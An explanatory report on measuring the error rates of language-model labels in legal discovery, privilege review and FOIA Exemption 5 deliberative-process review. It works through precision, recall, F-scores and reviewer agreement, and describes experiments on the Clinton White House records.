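# Reliability of labels written by language models in legal document review and privilege review of government records

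## What is being labelled, and how errors are counted

In legal document review, people sort records into categories that determine who may see them. Lawyers do this before handing documents to the other side in a lawsuit, and government staff do it before releasing records to the public. The category they assign to a document, paragraph or sentence is its label, such as "responsive", "privileged" or "exempt". In the last few years, reviewers have begun to get labels from large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, by supplying the text and describing the category in ordinary English. Whether anyone should act on those labels depends on how often the model is wrong and who is harmed by its errors.

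### Three labelling jobs

In US civil litigation, each party can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers call this stage discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. A document is responsive if the request covers it. The party that holds the documents sorts them, usually with junior lawyers making a first pass. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-analyses a case study in which a team of contract lawyers labelled 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid industry records in this way.

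The same lawyers then have to find the responsive documents their client may withhold, chiefly under the attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Many teams start with a keyword search. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) lists "Legal", "Attorney", "Privilege" and "Counsel" among the popular search terms; counsel presume that matching documents are potentially privileged and read them to confirm.

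The third job is reviewing government records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to anyone who asks, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 5 covers, among other things, the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal agency material that is both predecisional and deliberative. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 5* explains that the exemption brings the privileges of civil discovery into FOIA, so a requester cannot use the Act to get what a litigant could not. An agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, so the label should apply to a passage rather than a whole document. In practice, *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) reports, FOIA office staff are short of time and often decide document by document at first. If the requester appeals, a different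 reviewer, often an attorney, goes through the withheld records again by paragraph.

People automate this work because there is so much of it. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, 13.7% more than the year before. They processed 1,635,055, also a record, but ended the year with a backlog of 339,671 requests past the statutory deadline, which is normally twenty working days. That backlog was 27% larger than a year earlier. Meanwhile, the full-time FOIA workforce shrank from 5,628 to 4,823. Agencies processed about 339 requests per full-time staff member, compared with about 187 in fiscal year 2015.

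Agencies decided on exemptions in 824,767 of the processed requests, roughly half. They closed the others for procedural reasons, most often because they found no records. Three quarters of the requests with an exemption decision ended in partial release, which means someone went through the records and marked what to remove. Exemption 5 made up only 6% of the exemptions cited, against 61% for the two privacy exemptions, but applying it is a different kind of work, and software that finds names and phone numbers doesn't help with it.

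A request can also cover a very large number of documents. The National Archives holds 634 million White House emails. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that the public can see less than 1% of them, largely because archivists screen them by hand for personal and other exempt information. In litigation, the concern is cost. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), which has three authors from the review-software company Relativity, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. It also cites a 2012 survey by the research organisation RAND that put review at 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents.

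### From search terms to written instructions

The oldest method is for people to read every document. When collections grew too large for that, lawyers used search terms and read only the hits. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched the records of a train accident on 51 topics until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Yet 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, and Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, conclude that people mistake a set of mostly relevant hits for a complete one. In later trials at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, search terms found an average of 57% of the relevant documents in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008.

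Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaced the search terms with a classifier. Lawyers label some of the documents, and the software learns which features of the text go with each label and predicts labels for the unread documents. In the earlier version, TAR 1, lawyers label a training set, test the classifier against a separate control set, and add training documents until the predictions are good enough, before running it over the whole collection. In TAR 2, which has no separate training stage, the classifier re-ranks the unread documents as reviewers work and typically sends them the ones most likely to be relevant next.

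In 2011 Grossman and Cormack reported that two methods of technology-assisted review (TAR) had done at least as well as exhaustive manual review with a tiny fraction of the effort. A US court approved the use of TAR the following year. Most of the TAR methods at TREC had done worse than manual review, but Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors cited the good results to sell existing search products as TAR.

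To use a language model, the lawyer writes a description of the category, called a prompt, and the model applies it to each document without training on thousands of the lawyer's past decisions. Ahmadia and colleagues treat this as TAR 1 with a language model as the classifier. Lawyers still label a control set without seeing the model's labels, then revise the prompt until the model's labels agree well enough with their own.

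A model can label a text correctly but make a mistake in its explanation, so a reviewer who accepts the label still has to check the reason. In *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (2023), Baron, Rollings and Oard gave ChatGPT-3.5 paragraphs from the files of two Clinton White House officials. Their simplest prompt that asked for a reason was "Would the following be protected under FOIA exemption 5? Explain your reasoning." Another version also asked for case law, and they used it on a paragraph giving the test scores, ethnic make-up and enrolment of 2,200 at a high school the president was to visit. The model correctly answered that the information "does not appear to be protected under FOIA exemption 5", because it was a general description of a school and had no connection with agency decision-making. But it wrongly added that there was no relevant case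 law, when courts have routinely held that factual material falls outside the exemption.

Newer instructions tie the answer down. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, gave two models one sentence at a time. In one version of the instruction the model had to consider whether the sentence concerned a matter still undecided, then whether it expressed an opinion, recommendation or deliberation and not a fact, and only then to give a label, 1 for deliberative and 0 for anything else. The reply had this form:

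```
{"step1": "...", "step2": "...", "deliberative": 0 or 1}
```

In their data, human experts gave the label 1 to a sentence suggesting an announcement that the AmeriCorps service programme would expand into child care, and the label 0 to a sentence estimating that up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly. The experts' labels are called reference labels, and researchers score a model against them.

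The order of the fields matters because a language model produces its answer a word or so at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and what it has already written. Written reasoning can therefore influence the label only if it comes before the label. Baron and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often announced its decision before citing a case. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), an evaluation of open-source models for legal document review, puts an explanation field before the classification.

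### Suggestion, decision or training data

An error rate for a labelling tool means little unless the reader knows how the labels are used. In the most cautious arrangement, the label is a suggestion and a human reviewer decides. In another, the label is final, and every document the model labels responsive goes to the other side. Cormack and Grossman call these filtered and unfiltered review, and their re-analysis shows how much the results can differ with the same software and documents. When the labels of aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, were final, the production included 88% of the documents that a subject-matter expert considered responsive. When a contract lawyer also had to agree, the figure was 59.5%, because the lawyers rejected many documents that the expert would have kept.

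The third use is to train a smaller model on labels written by a large one. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) describes a small model trained to extract terms from contracts, using 89,517 labels that a frontier language model generated and a panel of other models filtered. The final test used a separate set with human labels. Scattered mistakes in training labels may partly cancel out. Cormack and Grossman found that a classifier trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels agreed with the expert slightly better than the lawyers themselves did. But if the large model makes the same mistake every time, the small model will learn it. Human labels in the test set matter because a test set labelled by the same large model would count that mistake as correct.

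### One table, and the numbers that come out of it

Suppose a company's lawyers have 1,000 documents, 50 of which are privileged according to the reference labels, which can themselves be wrong. Model A labels 80 documents privileged, and 40 of those match the reference labels.

| | Truly privileged | Truly not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: "privileged" | 40 true positives | 40 false positives | 80 |
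| Model A: "not privileged" | 10 false negatives | 910 true negatives | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A positive is a document that the model puts in the category. It is a true positive if it belongs there and a false positive if it does not. A false negative is a document that the model wrongly leaves out, and a true negative is one that it rightly leaves out.

Prevalence, which e-discovery practitioners call richness, is the share of the collection that truly belongs to the category, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. It does not depend on the model. Recall is the share of the truly privileged documents that the model labelled privileged, 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's "privileged" labels that were right, 40 of 80, or 50%. The elusion rate is the share of the documents the model labelled not privileged that are in fact privileged, 10 of 920, or 1.1%.

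Accuracy is the share of all labels that were right, which here is 40 plus 910 out of 1,000, or 95%. A program that labelled every document "not privileged" without reading any would get 950 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy would also be 95%. When a category is rare, accuracy depends mostly on the true negatives, so most work on document review reports precision and recall, often with a score that combines the two.

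The usual combined score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Model A that is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or 0.615. F2 is a variant that leans towards recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Model A's F2 is 2.0 / 2.8, or 0.714. Larooij and Graus describe F2 as weighing recall twice as much as precision, which is the standard description but slightly understates how strongly it favours recall. In counts, F2 is 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP), where TP is true positives, FN is false negatives and FP is false positives, so each missed document weighs four times as much as each false alarm.

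Now take a more sparing Model B, which labels only 40 of the same documents privileged and is right about 30.

| | Model A | Model B | Label nothing privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 75% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.714 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Elusion rate | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on accuracy, precision and F1, but it misses 20 privileged documents, while Model A misses 10. Model A scores higher on F2. Anyone who picks a model by one of these scores is judging which errors matter more, even if they don't realize it.

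Elusion rates are easy to misread because a review can have a low one and still miss many privileged documents. Elusion is the percentage of documents set aside that are in fact privileged, and recall is the percentage of all privileged documents that the review caught. Model A had an elusion rate of 1.1% but a recall of 80%, because most of the documents it set aside were never privileged. Ahmadia and colleagues give a starker example, in which a review of a million documents, 10% of them responsive, labels 100,000 as responsive and has an elusion rate of 5%. Its recall is only 55%.

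Precision also depends on prevalence. Model A wrongly flags 40 of the 950 ordinary documents, about 4.2%, and catches 80% of the privileged ones. If only 10 of the thousand documents were privileged and both rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 and wrongly flag about 42, so its precision would fall from 50% to 16%. Prevalence in real collections is often this low or lower. Cormack and Grossman put it at an estimated 7.3% in the opioid dataset and between 0.3% and 1.5% for the topics in the 2009 TREC trials. The best methods in those trials still reached a precision of 67% to 88%, but high precision at such low prevalence requires a very low rate of false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a method with 80% recall and 80% precision wrongly flags only about one irrelevant document in 800.

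F1 can also mislead when prevalence is high, because labelling everything exempt then scores well. Not counting headers, signature blocks and other trivial text, 45% of the White House paragraphs that Baron and colleagues gave to ChatGPT were exempt. Labelling them all exempt gives a precision of 45%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.620. None of their five prompts had a higher F1. An F1 of 0.6 would be respectable in a collection with 5% prevalence, where labelling everything exempt scores 0.095.

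### What each error costs

In the privilege example, the 10 false negatives are confidential exchanges with a lawyer that now go to the opposing party, and the 40 false positives are documents that the opposing party had a right to see but will not get. Errors on FOIA exemptions have similar effects, since a missed passage is released to the public and a wrongly flagged one is withheld from people entitled to it. Errors on responsiveness have the opposite effects. A false negative deprives the requesting party of evidence, while a false positive hands over an irrelevant document and adds to the cost of review. High recall is therefore good for a requester if the label was "responsive", but if it was "exempt", the requester should also ask about precision.

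People who build exemption classifiers mostly treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. Larooij and Graus argue that failing to redact something sensitive can do much more harm than suggesting too many redactions, so they choose F2. Baron and colleagues say that FOIA reviewers have the same priority, and that it helps to explain FOIA delays. This priority is defensible for an agency, but others may weigh the errors differently. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the core values of the Act are to disclose as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. Someone who shares that view might reverse the weights and count each false alarm four times as heavily as a miss. On that measure, F0.5, Model B scores 0.714 and Model A scores 0.541.

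Human checking is also more likely to catch wrongly flagged documents than missed ones. If lawyers read the 80 documents that Model A flagged, they can correct the 40 it flagged wrongly, but the 10 it missed are among the 920 unflagged documents, which might never be checked.

After records are released, anyone can notice a passage that the agency should have withheld, but a requester looking at a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether the label was right. Requesters can appeal, but few do. According to the Department of Justice, agencies withheld something under an exemption in roughly 669,000 of the requests they closed in fiscal year 2025, and they received about 32,000 administrative appeals of all kinds. Even if every appeal had concerned a withholding, about 95% of those decisions would not have been appealed.

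## Turning a legal test into instructions and reference labels

Lawyers have to decide which passages the deliberative process privilege covers before anyone can count a model's errors. They use a test with several parts, some of which depend on facts that are not in the document, such as when the agency made its decision. A model that sees only the text has to guess at these facts, as does an expert who writes reference labels from it.

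### The elements of the deliberative process privilege

Exemption 5 applies only to records that stay within an agency or pass between agencies. That is easy to establish when the author and all the recipients work in the executive branch. Courts also let agencies withhold advice given by some outsiders. According to the Department of Justice, courts look at whether the agency asked for the advice and whether the outsider was in effect working as an employee. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Department of the Interior, because the tribes were seeking a government benefit at the expense of other applicants.

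The record must also be predecisional, meaning that it came before the agency's final decision on the matter. The agency doesn't always have to name that decision, since agencies continually review their policies and many recommendations never lead to a decision. But some appeals courts have required agencies to name one, according to *Deliberative Process Privilege*, a guide for requesters from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Courts also consider who had the power to decide and who sent the document to whom. Advice to a superior is more likely to be predecisional than a message to a subordinate, which may explain a decision already made. A recommendation stays predecisional after the decision, but it loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it.

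To be deliberative, a record must be part of the give-and-take by which the agency reaches a decision. Recommendations and opinions on policy qualify, but facts usually do not. The agency must release any facts it can reasonably separate from the deliberative material.

The exception is a set of facts whose selection reveals someone's judgement. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, protected a summary of public testimony that staff had prepared for the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, because staff had to judge which facts were significant. In 1993 the same court protected most of the factual material in a report on Kurt Waldheim, the former UN Secretary-General, but not a chronology of his military career, which collected the essential facts without a point of view. According to the Department of Justice, another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit,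 has declined to follow this reasoning and holds that facts do not become privileged merely because someone has summarised them. The correct label for a factual summary can therefore depend on where the requester sues.

Congress added two limits in 2016. The privilege no longer covers records created 25 years or more before the date of the request. For requests made after June 30, 2016, an agency can withhold a privileged record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release.

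### Why the line between fact and opinion is not mechanical

In June 2007 an FBI agent posed as an Associated Press journalist to identify a student who was emailing bomb threats to a school. The student clicked a link to a fake news article and unwittingly installed software that revealed the computer's location. After the ruse became public in 2014, the Reporters Committee and the Associated Press asked for records about it, and the dispute went to court. Judge Millett, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2021), reviewed the disputed records group by group.

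| Records | Does the privilege apply? | Did the government show foreseeable harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about the FBI director's letter to a newspaper defending the tactic | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| Emails about changing the policy | Yes | Yes | Withheld |
| Drafts of an inspector general's report on the affair | Yes | No | Not exempt |
| The FBI's factual corrections to that report | Not shown | No | Not exempt |
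| Draft slides explaining the existing policy | No | No | Not exempt |

Even for the factual corrections, which look like the easy case, Millett considered more than whether they were facts. The opinion calls the distinction between fact and opinion a "rough guide" and "not a wooden rule". It examines the form that the FBI filled in, which had spaces for the location of an error, the fact in question and the correction, but no apparent room for comment. It also considers the FBI's role as the subject of the report rather than its author, which meant that the FBI was not deciding what belonged in it. The same court had earlier protected draft agency histories, which are full of facts, because writing a history involves editorial judgement.

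Nobody disputed the government's argument that the slides were drafts, but they were not protected because they only described a policy already in place. The court treated the emails about the director's letter as predecisional because Congress and the press were pushing the FBI to abandon an existing policy and its leaders were working out how to save it. Without that pressure, the emails could easily have failed for the same reason as the slides, since the letter defended that policy. The director had sent the emails to subordinates, which usually counts against protection, but here both sides of the exchange were part of the deliberation.

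The requesters accepted that the draft report was predecisional and deliberative, but the government still lost on the harm requirement because its statements about harm were boilerplate that could have described any deliberative record. It had to explain how release "would", not "could", impair its deliberations. A reviewer who correctly labelled every page of the draft "predecisional and deliberative" would still have been wrong to conclude that the agency could withhold it.

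### Attorney-client privilege

The attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice and the replies, including when the client is a government agency. The privilege does not depend on litigation, unlike the separate protection for lawyers' litigation papers, known as attorney work product.

According to the Department of Justice, attorney-client privilege fundamentally applies to the facts that a client tells a lawyer, and extends to the advice the lawyer bases on them. The instruction "facts are not exempt" would therefore be badly wrong for attorney-client review, though roughly right for deliberative process, so a team that handles both should not reuse the wording.

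A lawyer's name in the address line also does not show that an email asks for legal advice. Elena Kagan, whose White House files supply most of the test documents described below, was a lawyer working on domestic policy. To label an email sent to her, a reviewer would need to know whether the sender wanted a legal opinion or a view on the policy.

### What a reader can tell from the page

| Element | What the text may show | What someone may have to find out |
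|---|---|---|
| Within or between agencies | Names, addresses, letterhead | Whether an outsider was advising at the agency's request or pursuing an interest of their own |
| Predecisional | Date of the document, talk of open options | When the agency decided, who had the power to decide, whether it later adopted the document |
| Deliberative | Recommendations, opinions, arguments for and against | What part the document played in the decision |
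| Separable facts | Which passages state facts | What larger body of facts the author chose them from |
| Less than 25 years old | Date of the document | Date of the request |
| Foreseeable harm | How sensitive the subject looks | How release would affect similar deliberations now |
| Lawyer and client | Names and job titles | Whether the lawyer was acting as a lawyer for that client |
| Confidential | Listed recipients | Whether anyone passed the message to outsiders |
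| Legal advice | A legal question or answer | Why the client wrote, if the text mixes law with business or policy |

No row of the table can always be decided from the document alone. The deliberative element comes closest, because recommendations are usually recognizable from their wording. Checking the age limit only requires subtracting the document's date from the date of the request, so there is no reason to use a language model for it. Foreseeable harm is the hardest to judge from the document, because it depends on what the agency is doing today.

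Larooij and Graus's step-by-step prompt included definitions of "predecisional" and "deliberative" based on a federal regulation, but the model still had to judge from a single sentence whether the matter was undecided. A model can reasonably infer that an issue is open when a sentence suggests that officials "could also announce" something. Many sentences contain no such clue, and the prompt does not include the date of the decision, the recipients, the 25-year limit or foreseeable harm. Those omissions are reasonable in an experiment on recognising deliberative language, but an agency could not use the resulting label as its decision.

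In a real review, staff can look up many of the missing facts once per request and put them in the instructions: what the agency decided and when, who had authority, and which outsiders were advising it. The model also needs to be able to answer that it cannot tell and name the missing fact, so that a person can find it. If the model can answer only 1 or 0, a guess about the date of a decision looks the same as a confident reading of a recommendation. Harm is better handled afterwards. Millett allows agencies to group similar records and explain the harm for each group, so a label for the type of record (draft report, advice to a superior, slides) may be more useful at that stage than a model's opinion about harm.

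### Sentence, paragraph or document

The law requires agencies to release separable material, which favours labelling small units. Suppose a memo has ten paragraphs and two contain recommendations. A single label for the whole memo would mean either withholding eight paragraphs that the requester should get or releasing two that the agency could protect. But when a document is split into smaller units, each unit loses the context of who wrote to whom, when, and in what kind of document.

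Baron and colleagues saw the effect of losing that information when they added 286 paragraphs from documents that a human reviewer would rule out at once, such as newspaper articles, which no agency wrote. Their classifiers processed each paragraph in isolation, and the best F1 fell from 0.703 to 0.674. Part of that fall comes from the lower prevalence, but the researchers concluded that software processing one paragraph at a time could not easily exclude documents that people could. They suggested filtering out such documents first.

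Paragraphs can also mix fact and opinion. In a January 1998 email about needle exchange from their collection, a paragraph labelled exempt reports that the health department planned to do nothing until a nominee was confirmed, then adds that a delay would mean rethinking the timing. Another paragraph, which says that the email's author would meet AIDS groups that week, is labelled not exempt. A reviewer working sentence by sentence might release the report of the department's plan and withhold the remark about timing, or decide that the plan reveals the deliberation and withhold both.

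Sentences allow the finest separation but depend most on the surrounding text for their meaning. For example, "That would be a mistake" is an opinion, but a reader needs the previous sentence to know what it is about. Labelling units smaller than a sentence brings little benefit, because courts may excuse an agency from spending significant time picking out scattered words and phrases that carry almost no information. Courts also do not require separation when facts and deliberation are inextricably intertwined.

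A practical compromise is to label sentences or paragraphs while giving the model the whole document, including its header. Reviewers need to score the model on the same unit they will act on. If a model finds one of five exempt sentences in a document, its recall is 100% when scored by document and 20% when scored by sentence.

### The Clinton White House collection

Researchers need public documents that are full of deliberation, but these are rare because agencies withhold deliberative records. Baron and colleagues could not find enough records that an agency had withheld under Exemption 5 and later released, and the pandemic had closed the National Archives' reading rooms, so they turned to the Clinton Presidential Library's website. Presidential records have their own restriction for confidential advice, which is similar but not identical to the deliberative process privilege. The restriction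 lasts at most 12 years, and after that nobody can use Exemption 5 to withhold the records.

A search for "Elena Kagan" returned 2,945 PDF files, and the team chose 32 of them, containing 432 documents. A search for "Cynthia Rice", another lawyer on the White House Domestic Policy Council, returned 1,072 files, and the team chose five, containing 77 documents. They picked files that seemed to hold a reasonable amount of deliberative material, so the collection does not show how common such material is.

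The files went into five batches: K1, K2, K3 and K5 from Kagan, and R4 from Rice. Reviewer A, the lead author and an attorney with expertise in FOIA law, labelled every batch paragraph by paragraph. For the first four batches, Reviewer A skipped documents unlikely to contain exempt material. For the fifth, the team kept such documents as a separate batch, which supplied the 286 easy paragraphs. Headers and signature blocks were labelled "trivial" and counted as not exempt.

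The labels simplify the law. Reviewer A did not apply the foreseeable-harm test, treated every document as a draft, even final ones, and labelled each paragraph either entirely exempt or entirely non-exempt. The team also considered only the deliberative process privilege, so a paragraph labelled "not exempt" might still contain legal advice or personal information that an agency could withhold.

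### How far two lawyers agree

A second attorney with FOIA expertise, Reviewer B, independently labelled the 447 paragraphs of batch K2. To describe how well two reviewers agree, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take 1,000 paragraphs with these labels:

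| | Second reviewer: privileged | Second reviewer: not privileged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: privileged | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| First reviewer: not privileged | 70 | 650 | 720 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 850 paragraphs, or 85%. If each had assigned the same number of "privileged" labels at random, both would have chosen "privileged" for 7.6% of paragraphs (0.28 × 0.27) and "not privileged" for 52.6% (0.72 × 0.73). Chance agreement is therefore 60.1%, and kappa is (0.850 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or about 0.62.

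Kappa matters most when a category is rare. Suppose the reviewers disagreed on the same 150 paragraphs but both chose "privileged" for only 20 and "not privileged" for 830. They still agree on 85%, but chance agreement is now 82.8% and kappa is only 0.13. Without the table, a reader can't tell from "85% agreement" which of the two cases occurred.

On batch K2, Reviewers A and B agreed on 372 of 447 paragraphs, or 83%, with a kappa of 0.67. Baron and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But in 69 of the 75 disagreements, Reviewer B marked the paragraph exempt and Reviewer A did not. Overall, Reviewer B considered 51% of the batch exempt and Reviewer A 37%. An office relying on Reviewer A would release noticeably more from the same files than one relying on Reviewer B, and kappa does not measure that difference.

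When the attorneys discussed their labels, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points and prepared questions and answers for officials about to announce a policy. The law on these documents is unsettled. The Department of Justice cites several appeals courts that protect discussions of how to present a policy already decided, and some district courts that do not. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites a 2021 ruling under which talking points become final once staff give them to an official to use. Better training would not remove this kind of disagreement, so whoever writes the instructions has to put a rule for talking points in them, so that the model and the human reviewers at least apply the same one.

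The two attorneys reached consensus on every paragraph. Reviewer A changed position on 60 of the 75 disputed paragraphs and Reviewer B on 15, which left 222 exempt paragraphs. Measured against that consensus, Reviewer A's original labels had 99% precision but only 74% recall. Reviewer A labelled the other batches alone, so nobody knows how many of those labels would have changed after a similar discussion.

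### What faulty reference labels do to a score

Imagine a model whose labels for batch K2 match the final consensus exactly. Its measured performance depends on whose labels the researcher uses:

| Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's first labels | 74% | 99% |
| Reviewer B's first labels | 98% | 95% |
| Consensus | 100% | 100% |

If Reviewer A were the only expert, a researcher would conclude that a quarter of the model's "exempt" labels were false alarms, and might rewrite the instructions to make the model more cautious. The model would then do worse by the standard both attorneys eventually accepted.

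The distortion grows when the category is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are privileged, and an expert finds all 100 but wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 as privileged. The reference set then contains 199 "privileged" documents, 99 of which are errors. A flawless model marks only the 100 real ones, so the 99 errors count as misses and its measured recall is about 50%, even though the expert labeled 99% of the documents correctly.

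Errors in an expert's reference labels can also raise a model's score if the model makes the same errors. If the expert misses 20 of the 100 privileged documents and the model misses the same 20, the model's measured recall is 100% but its true recall is 80%. Shared errors are most likely when both rely on the same shortcut, or when someone has revised the prompt until the model agrees with that expert. Errors that the two make independently usually lower the score.

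A common remedy is to ask a senior lawyer to look again at every document on which the model and the reference labels disagree. This fixes errors, but it misses any that the model and the reference labels share. In the last example, it would find none of the 20 missed documents, because the model and the reference labels agree on all of them. The senior lawyer should also check a random sample of the documents on which the two labels agree, preferably without seeing either label.

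Scoring the reviewers against each other also helps. Reviewer A had an F1 of 0.81 on batch K2 with Reviewer B's first labels as the reference. A model that scores 0.81 against either attorney agrees with that attorney about as well as the other attorney did. A model that scores 0.95 against one attorney may have learned that attorney's habits in addition to the law.

### Changing the custodian, reviewer or topic

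Baron and colleagues trained classifiers on some of these labels and tested them on others. In the easiest arrangement, the training and test paragraphs came from the same custodian (the person whose files they were) and the same reviewer. The table gives the best F1 among the trained classifiers and the F1 from labelling every paragraph exempt.

| Training labels | Test labels | Best F1 | Everything exempt |
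|---|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Reviewer A | Same batches, held-out paragraphs | 0.703 | 0.493 |
| Rice, Reviewer A | Same batch, held-out paragraphs | 0.707 | 0.387 |
| Kagan, Reviewer A | Rice, Reviewer A | 0.573 | 0.390 |
| Rice, Reviewer A | Kagan, Reviewer A | 0.538 | 0.493 |
| Kagan K2, Reviewer B | Same batch, held-out paragraphs | 0.821 | 0.677 |
| Kagan K1, K3 and K5, Reviewer A | Kagan K2, Reviewer B | 0.780 | 0.678 |
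| Kagan K2, Reviewer B | Kagan K1, K3 and K5, Reviewer A | 0.526 | 0.481 |

Classifiers did much worse when the custodian changed. One trained on Rice's files and tested on Kagan's did only slightly better than labelling everything exempt. The researchers then removed headers and other trivial paragraphs and reported one example each of changing the custodian, the reviewer and both. No trained classifier beat that baseline in any of the three examples.

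The effect of the reviewer is harder to isolate. Only K2 had labels from a second reviewer, so every test that changed the reviewer also changed the batch, and each batch covered different subjects. The scores of 0.780 and 0.526 in the last two rows also differ partly because about half the K2 paragraphs were exempt, compared with a third in the other batches. To separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the batch, the researchers would have had to score the same K2 predictions against each reviewer's labels.

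Performance also varied by topic. When the team trained classifiers on every other topic and tested them on paragraphs about drugs policy, the largest topic, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.254 to 0.552, while labelling every paragraph exempt scored 0.516. On most topics, though, at least one classifier did significantly better than that baseline.

These classifiers learned from words, which likely explains why they struggled when the vocabulary changed. Larooij and Graus argue that a language model partly avoids this problem because it needs no training on a custodian's files. That seems right for vocabulary, but a team that adjusts its prompt to fit one lawyer's labels can still build in that lawyer's reading of the law and apply it to every other custodian's files in the agency.

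### The "always deliberative" label

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, later relabelled the Clinton collection sentence by sentence. They wanted a label that software could assign from the sentence alone, so they asked whether each sentence was "always deliberative, regardless of context". They examined each sentence in the paragraphs that the original reviewer had marked exempt. In documents internal to the government, they labelled every sentence of a non-exempt paragraph negative. They dropped non-exempt paragraphs from all other documents.

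One document lists options under the words "The president could:", and one of them describes a maths and science quiz that parents could download. The attorney had marked the paragraph exempt because the opening words make it a proposal. Read alone, its sentences describe a programme, so they do not count as always deliberative. An agency that withheld only the sentences with a positive label would release the proposal.

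The label can also be too broad, because it does not depend on whether the agency had already decided, who received the document, or whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. The original reviewer treated every document as a draft, so an opinion in a final document can be labeled positive. The MITRE team used the negative paragraphs without relabeling them, so any exempt passage the original reviewer missed is still labeled negative.

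Larooij and Graus used 4,502 of these sentences, 29% of them positive. Like the MITRE team, they left out batch K5, where only 8% were positive. K5 is probably closer to what a FOIA office would find in an unsorted file, because Reviewer A had skipped unpromising documents when labelling the other batches. If only 8% of sentences were positive, a model with the same recall and false positive rate would have much lower precision.

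They acknowledge that real reviewers use the rest of the document, that the sentences come from only two custodians, and that the law can be read in different ways. A model with a perfect score on this label would be very good at recognising deliberative language, but it would still release the quiz proposal, and someone would still have to supply the date of the agency's decision.

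## Labelling deliberative passages in government records: methods and error rates

Researchers have used keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models to find deliberative passages in the Clinton White House collection. With the right instructions, small language models find more of these passages than the best trained classifier, but they also wrongly label many more passages as deliberative. Which is better depends on how the agency weighs missed passages against false positives and on how much of the file is deliberative.

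### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and flagging everything

Baron and colleagues first searched Kagan's files for words they expected to find in deliberative paragraphs, such as "option", "recommendation", "proposal", "candid" and "ongoing". The search found only 32% of the exempt paragraphs, and 53% of the paragraphs it flagged were exempt. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns from the word counts of labelled paragraphs, found 72%, and 67% of the paragraphs it flagged were exempt. Only "option" from the original list was among the twenty words that a second classifier relied on most to recognise exempt text. Some of the other nineteen, such as "vouchers", came from the subjects of Kagan's files.

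They compared every method with the baseline of marking every paragraph exempt. Its recall is 100% and its precision equals the prevalence, p, so its combined scores are:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

F2 = 5p / (1 + 4p)

At a prevalence of 45%, for example, the baseline has an F2 score of 0.80. A method that scores lower may still save reviewers some time, but its score is not evidence that it does.

Later classifiers used more than word counts. Giannella, Branting and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automated Detection of FOIA Deliberative Process Privilege Content*, got significantly better results by adding more complex linguistic features. They improved the results further with BERT, an older kind of language model that learns a category from labelled examples instead of written instructions. A BERT classifier is the main alternative to the newer models on this collection.

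### ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023

In the first test of a generative model on the deliberative process privilege, Baron and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 about 1,719 non-trivial paragraphs, one at a time. The shortest of their five prompts was "Would the following be protected under FOIA exemption 5?" The other four also asked for an explanation, and some asked for case law, included the document's header, or did both.

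ChatGPT answered in prose and often hedged, for example by writing that a text "would likely be exempt". One of the researchers therefore sorted the answers into five groups: definitely exempt, possibly exempt, unsure, possibly not exempt and definitely not exempt. Most answers opened with stock phrases and could be sorted in batches, but slightly over 200 had to be sorted individually. The team then scored the answers in two ways. The lenient method accepted "possibly" as an answer, while the strict method counted it as an error. Both methods counted "unsure" as an error.

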